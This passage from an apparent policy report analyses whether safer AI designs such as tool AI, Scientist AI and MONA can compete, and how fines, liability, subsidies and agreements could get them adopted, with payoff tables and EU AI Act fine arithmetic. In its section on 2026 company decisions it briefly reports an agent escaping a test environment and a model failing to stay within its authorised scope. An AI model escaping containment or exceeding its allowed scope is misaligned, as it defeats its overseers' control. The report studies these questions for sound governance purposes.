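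The clearest disagreement is over limits on autonomy. Hubinger had serious doubts about whether microscope AI could compete without agents, while Shah and colleagues think that limiting autonomy would give up little value. They disagree partly because they mean different things by a limit. One of the DeepMind paper's examples is a self-driving car whose passenger chooses the destination and can stop the car at any time. The car is an agent under human control because it does all the driving, whereas a strict tool AI would only recommend when to turn.

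Hubinger and Shah et al. both expect short-horizon approval to reduce competitiveness somewhat, but neither says by how much. The ratings of interpretability also differ less than they seem to, because a method can be competitive and still be unable to support a release decision. Dung and Mai think adjusting a model's internal representations has little effect on competitiveness, while Shah et al. consider interpretability too immature to verify that a model is safe.

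These judgements appear in separate publications but are not fully independent. Hubinger thanked Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, for comments on his draft. He also thanked Christiano, who had proposed the amplification and approval ideas behind several of the eleven proposals. Hubinger's paper and the DeepMind paper both cite Drexler on how much narrower systems could do. Bengio invented Scientist AI, co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, leads the international report and is on the steering committee of the Singapore consensus.

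The claim that experts "widely judge" a design uncompetitive can therefore mean that a few people who read one another's work find the same argument convincing. For Scientist AI, the comparative evidence is mostly Dung and Mai's prediction, which Bengio disputes. The case that strict tool AI is uncompetitive is stronger, because companies keep giving their products more freedom to act.

Companies' limited research on designs that would replace current methods also suggests that these designs are less competitive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two company papers on "safety by design", its category for approaches that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning. The companies may have judged such designs uncompetitive, or neglected them because their staff and equipment suit the current approach. Two papers are too few to show that the companies tested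 these designs and found them weaker.

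## Getting costly designs adopted by rules, money or agreement

Christiano distinguishes paying the alignment tax, which means using a safe design while it is still worse for business, from reducing it, which means finding a cheaper version of the design or a way to make an ordinary system safe. The distinction matters most for designs that companies have not yet adopted. One developer may use such a design because its leaders care enough about safety, or several may agree to use it so that none of them falls behind. Governments can also require developers to use it or subsidize part of the cost.

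### Why two developers may both skip a safe design

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 100 units of profit. If they use the same kind of design, each earns 50. If only one uses a safe design, it earns 30 and its rival earns 70. Each unrestricted system also carries a risk of accidents that costs each company 15 on average, because an accident at one damages trust in the other. Anthropic warned its investors of this risk in October 2026, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its view that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses".

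| | B uses the safe design | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the safe design | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 55 |
| A skips it | A 55, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

A earns 5 more by skipping the safe design whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 50 each by both using it. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which neither company has to count.

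The outcome would change if each unrestricted system cost both companies 25 instead of 15. A would then earn 45 by skipping the safe design when B used it. When B skipped it too, A would earn 0 by skipping and 5 by using it. Both companies would therefore use the safe design without any rule. In this example, a developer adopts the design voluntarily when the profit it gives up is smaller than the damage it would do to itself by skipping. Two companies with the same costs may therefore choose differently because they disagree about the risk.

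### What fines, damages and subsidies change

The next table shows A's average profit from using or skipping the safe design after various changes.

| Change | If B uses the safe design: A uses / skips | If B skips it: A uses / skips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 55 | 15 / 20 |
| Fine of 20, with a 50% chance of being caught | 50 / 45 | 15 / 10 |
| Fine of 20, with a 20% chance of being caught | 50 / 51 | 15 / 16 |
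| Damages for all harm to the public | 50 / 15 | 15 / −20 |
| The same, limited to what A can pay | 50 / 51 | 15 / 16 |
| Subsidy of 10 for using the safe design | 60 / 55 | 25 / 20 |
| Research that halves the safe design's disadvantage | 50 / 45 | 25 / 20 |

A mandate backed by a fine works only if the average fine exceeds the 5 units gained by skipping. A regulator that can block a release until it has seen the evidence avoids this problem, because skipping is no longer an option.

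The rows on damages assume that an unrestricted system has a 1% chance of doing 4,000 units of harm to the public, or 40 on average. A company that had to pay for all of it would never skip the safe design. But if company A is worth only 400, it can't pay more than that, so its average payment falls to 4 and skipping the safe design becomes profitable again. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Compulsory insurance would restore some of the incentive if insurers were willing to sell policies that large.

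A subsidy costs the public 20 units if both companies accept it. Funding research may be cheaper, since developers can keep using a better method after the funding ends.

An agreement between the companies doesn't change the table unless each can check what the other is doing. If A cheats and B finds out after a year, B will drop the safe design too. A gains 5 in the first year but loses 30 in every later one, so it does better by keeping the agreement. This doesn't hold in a race that one company can win outright. If a year's head start gave A the whole market, it would earn 70 a year after being caught, and would cheat even if it expected B to find out quickly.

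### A fine worth 11 days' turnover

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine deters a company only if the company would gain less by skipping a duty than the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 as $35 billion, and the last column uses that figure.

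| Chance of the maximum fine | Average fine in days' turnover | Average fine on $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | $1.05 billion |
| 50% | 5.5 | $525 million |
| 20% | 2.2 | $210 million |
| 5% | 0.5 | $53 million |

Suppose the law required the eight-week interpretability check described earlier, and a company lost a tenth of its sales while it waited. Skipping the check would save it 5.6 days' turnover, so it would comply only if it expected a better than even chance of the maximum fine. If it lost 30% of its sales, skipping the check would save almost 17 days' turnover, and even a certain fine would be too small to make it comply.

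Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's revenue. thezvi quotes $4.6 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so the maximum fine in 2026 would have been $138 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the maximum fine equaled about 18 hours of revenue.

The Commission also has a stronger power than the fine: it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that earned a fifth of its turnover there would lose the equivalent of 73 days' total turnover if it lost those sales for a year. The fine alone is therefore a poor measure of what a company risks, although the stronger power may not deter companies if the Commission rarely uses it.

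### Rules and money for particular designs

No law in force appears to require any of the designs described here. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security, but it lets developers choose the training method. Its closest provision to a tool AI rule requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. That provision has not yet taken effect and wouldn't require a person to approve each action. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

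Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, went much further in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to track large amounts of computing and to limit each AI system to 10^27 calculations in training and 10^20 calculations a second in use. He also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Systems that lack one of these qualities would face milder rules, which would give companies a financial reason to sell capable tools instead of general agents.

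Strict liability helps tool AI directly, but a compute cap also limits developers of inefficient safe designs. Under Aguirre's cap, a design that needs twice the compute can only match an ordinary system trained with half the limit. Its developer can't make up the difference with a larger training run, so the design stays almost eight months behind instead of about three, as worked out earlier for compute that stops growing. A cap slows the frontier, but it doesn't make designs that need extra compute, such as Scientist AI, more competitive unless regulators give them a higher limit.

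Amodei also wants liability, but only for companies that fail to take reasonable care. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such claims. This kind of liability may do less than Aguirre's version to get safer designs adopted. If no company uses MONA or a guaranteed-safe gatekeeper, a court may well decide that doing without them was reasonable. Companies would then be liable for using the standard method carelessly, but would have little reason to replace it.

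Bengio has proposed that a coalition of democratic governments fund and govern research on safe AI together. He has also become more urgent about stopping the advance towards systems nobody is sure how to control. In an interview after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, he told CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that society needed to do this, and that the need was most acute in the computing used to train the next generation. He said most computing now goes into training future systems instead of using existing ones for society's benefit. He left open what form regulation should take and, unlike Aguirre, did not propose a specific limit on compute.

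Public money for safe designs, such as the grants to LawZero and Britain's £59 million for Safeguarded AI, is still small compared with what the companies have. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. A $500 million demonstration of Scientist AI, in the range that Bengio thought would be enough, would use less than 0.4% of that. Anthropic's reasons for not running one are more likely to be doubt about the design and the demands on its best researchers' time than the expense, and a cash subsidy doesn't address those two problems very well.

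### What companies paid in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the fear of ending up with 15 in the payoff table while the rival gets 55. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

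In an earlier promise, made in 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safety protection before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning signs for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that its current version did include thresholds for the fourth level. Rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that a company can rewrite on its own.

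Yet OpenAI did accept some competitive loss later in the year. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after another of its agents escaped a test environment. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These decisions followed visible failures, so they are better evidence of the harm in continuing with an unreliable system than of willingness to give up competitiveness in advance for a safer design.

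Anthropic's delay to its next model is better evidence of willingness to accept a competitive loss in advance. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and transferred dozens of engineers to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research runs continued, which recovers part of the lost time, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

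The formula for converting compute into delay also works in reverse. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to using a design that needs 20% more compute. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it is equivalent to needing 37% more. Six weeks is the longest voluntary delay Anthropic has announced for a training run. A delay of that length would be enough for a design with a modest overhead, but not for one that doubles compute, let alone for sparse models.

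The money and time also went to the existing approach. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is strengthening protection of its model weights and revising its RL environments and pretraining data. None of the published measures replaces ordinary training with one of the safer designs.

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can sometimes reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a safe design attracted staff worth more than 5 units of profit, A would use it whatever B did. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in. Recruits can judge a published policy more easily than a training method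 that few outsiders understand.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the prospectus's warning that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way.

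A company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the sentence doesn't show that Anthropic expects a large loss. It also gives no figure for the slowdown. But the filing also reports that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a company that released its models a few months late would miss much of the period in which they sell best.

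Skipping safety work can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning from the company's prospectus that Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovered new abilities only after release. An investor would have to weigh this expense against the slower progress that safety work causes. The prospectus mentions both but doesn't compare them.

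Spending is just as hard to judge. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that a confidential draft of the filing described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no total. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. If the rest went to capability, that is roughly $1 of safety computing for every $16 of capability computing. This ratio is about 60 times the 0.1% that Cotton-Barratt thought society would manage easily, though one week's computing is only part of what he meant by investment.

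thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. That is a strong commercial reason to resist any design that would keep people, or a slow verifier, inside the research process. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help build the next one would limit Anthropic too, which is presumably why he wants a law that binds everyone.

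### Agreements without an inspector

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It changes the payoffs in the table only if the companies value their reputations or the auditors publish their findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed something stronger on 30 November. Amodei's essay calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing, independent evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*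 notes that OpenAI names neither a verifier nor a penalty. OpenAI's main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. Its chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

That weakness would be serious for the designs in this report. An agreement based on perplexity would leave out much of what RL adds after pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and train a far more capable agent than its rival. The agreement would not protect developers using MONA or process supervision from the competition that threatens them most.

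Both proposals leave the choice of design to the developer, which avoids locking in a method that may not work. A strict enough standard could still make a safe design worthwhile. If agents trained with ordinary RL kept failing a required test for deception, companies would have a reason to try something else. But if companies could pass by patching each failure, the rule would add to their costs without changing how they train agents.

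### Rivals abroad, hidden training and large companies

Chinese companies could gain from any restriction that binds only American ones. A design that needed twice the compute would use up between a quarter and five-sixths of the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei describes. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Yeni Şafak, so the same design could erase that lead.

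One reason Amodei rejects a complete pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He still thinks America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei does, and that China would not necessarily push the frontier as fast by itself. The two agree that this danger limits how much competitiveness America can give up for safety on its own, though it doesn't rule out giving up some.

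Countries would have to be able to check each other's compliance with an international agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down or stop if other leading laboratories verifiably did the same. Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей* quotes its warning that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheats takes the lead. Anthropic cited past agreements on intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification is possible, but said the verification systems and the trust behind them had taken decades to build.

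Checking that a company uses a particular design is harder than checking that it has paused training. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from chips and electricity, which is why Aguirre's cap starts with an accounting of the computing used. But two runs of the same size look identical from outside even if one uses MONA and the other uses ordinary RL. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the training code and logs, and some assurance that the company hadn't trained the model further afterwards.

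Evaluators inside companies might get that far, but early experience is mixed. thezvi writes that companies have given them less access than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and fears that companies will produce one document for the law and another for real decisions. Rules that apply only at release would also miss models in internal use. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run those models without their usual safeguards.

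The last objection is that rules protect the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained in response to Amodei's essay that laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would get to write the rules aimed at them and shut out newcomers. He also objected that the plan depends on the regulator behaving well. Compliance costs support part of his complaint, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If proving compliance cost $20 million, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million.

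Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News, so that start-up would pay nothing until it tried to compete there. By then it would probably be spending billions on training, and $20 million would be a minor expense. The objection is stronger against a mandate for one particular design, because the company that developed it would have the expertise, and perhaps the patents, that everyone else had to buy. Publicly funded research that anyone may use would reduce that advantage, which is a reason to fund the design before requiring it.
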